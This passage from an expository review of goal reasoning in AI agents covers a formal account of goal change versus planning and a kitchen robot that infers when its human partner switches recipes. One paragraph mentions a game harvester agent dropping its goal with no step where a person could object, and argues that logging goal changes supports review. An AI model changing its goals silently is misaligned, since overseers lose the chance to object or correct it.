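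Their definition makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it. In their model, an agent reconsiders its goals when one of the conditions it must maintain no longer holds. Those conditions do not change, so a critic could treat them as the agent's real goal and everything below them as planning. Similarly, if the player's permanent goal in the adventure game is to satisfy every request, then fetching an object is an ordinary subgoal.

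Cardona-Rivera and colleagues ask whether there are goal-reasoning problems that nobody can systematically convert into planning problems, but they don't prove that any exist. They also leave the algorithms for future work and report no experiments. They show that researchers can define goal change separately from planning, but they don't show that an agent needs a separate component for it.

Even if a planner could manage without representing goal changes explicitly, doing so lets people review them. When the harvester turned away from the blocked food, there was no separate step at which a person could have objected. A change from four bridges to three is a distinct step that the program can log, explain or hold for approval. This matters more in a military headquarters than in a game, because the ground commander may be relying on the original goal. A reward-maximising planner could report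 such changes too, but its designers would first have to specify which differences between plans count as a change of goal.

### When a person changes the goal

A robot that helps people has a different problem, because its partner may change goals without telling it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, give the example of a robot helping a mason lay bricks when it starts to rain. The mason moves indoors to put up drywall. The site is too noisy for conversation, so the robot has to infer the new goal when the mason reaches for drywall screws.

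The researchers tested their method in a shared kitchen with up to 30 recipes. The robot has a list of possible goals and a library of ways to achieve them. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions, since some of them may belong to an abandoned recipe. The robot assumes that the goal is the same as long as at least one subset fits a known way of making a single dish. Otherwise, it infers that the person has switched.

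The robot then works out which earlier actions are still relevant, favouring those common to many recipes, such as chopping vegetables that could go into a salad or a stew. It also chooses its own actions to make the person's next one more informative. If it does the jobs that many recipes share, the person's next job will belong to only a few recipes and so help to identify the dish. Ghose and colleagues report that the method identified the new goal quickly after a switch and outperformed the three methods they compared it with.

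This robot only selects goals from a list its designers supplied, so it doesn't transform them. The person decides what to cook, much as the user of GTrans decided what to do about a bridge, but the robot has to guess the decision from what the person does. It can therefore help with the wrong dish for a while, especially if the old and new recipes begin the same way.
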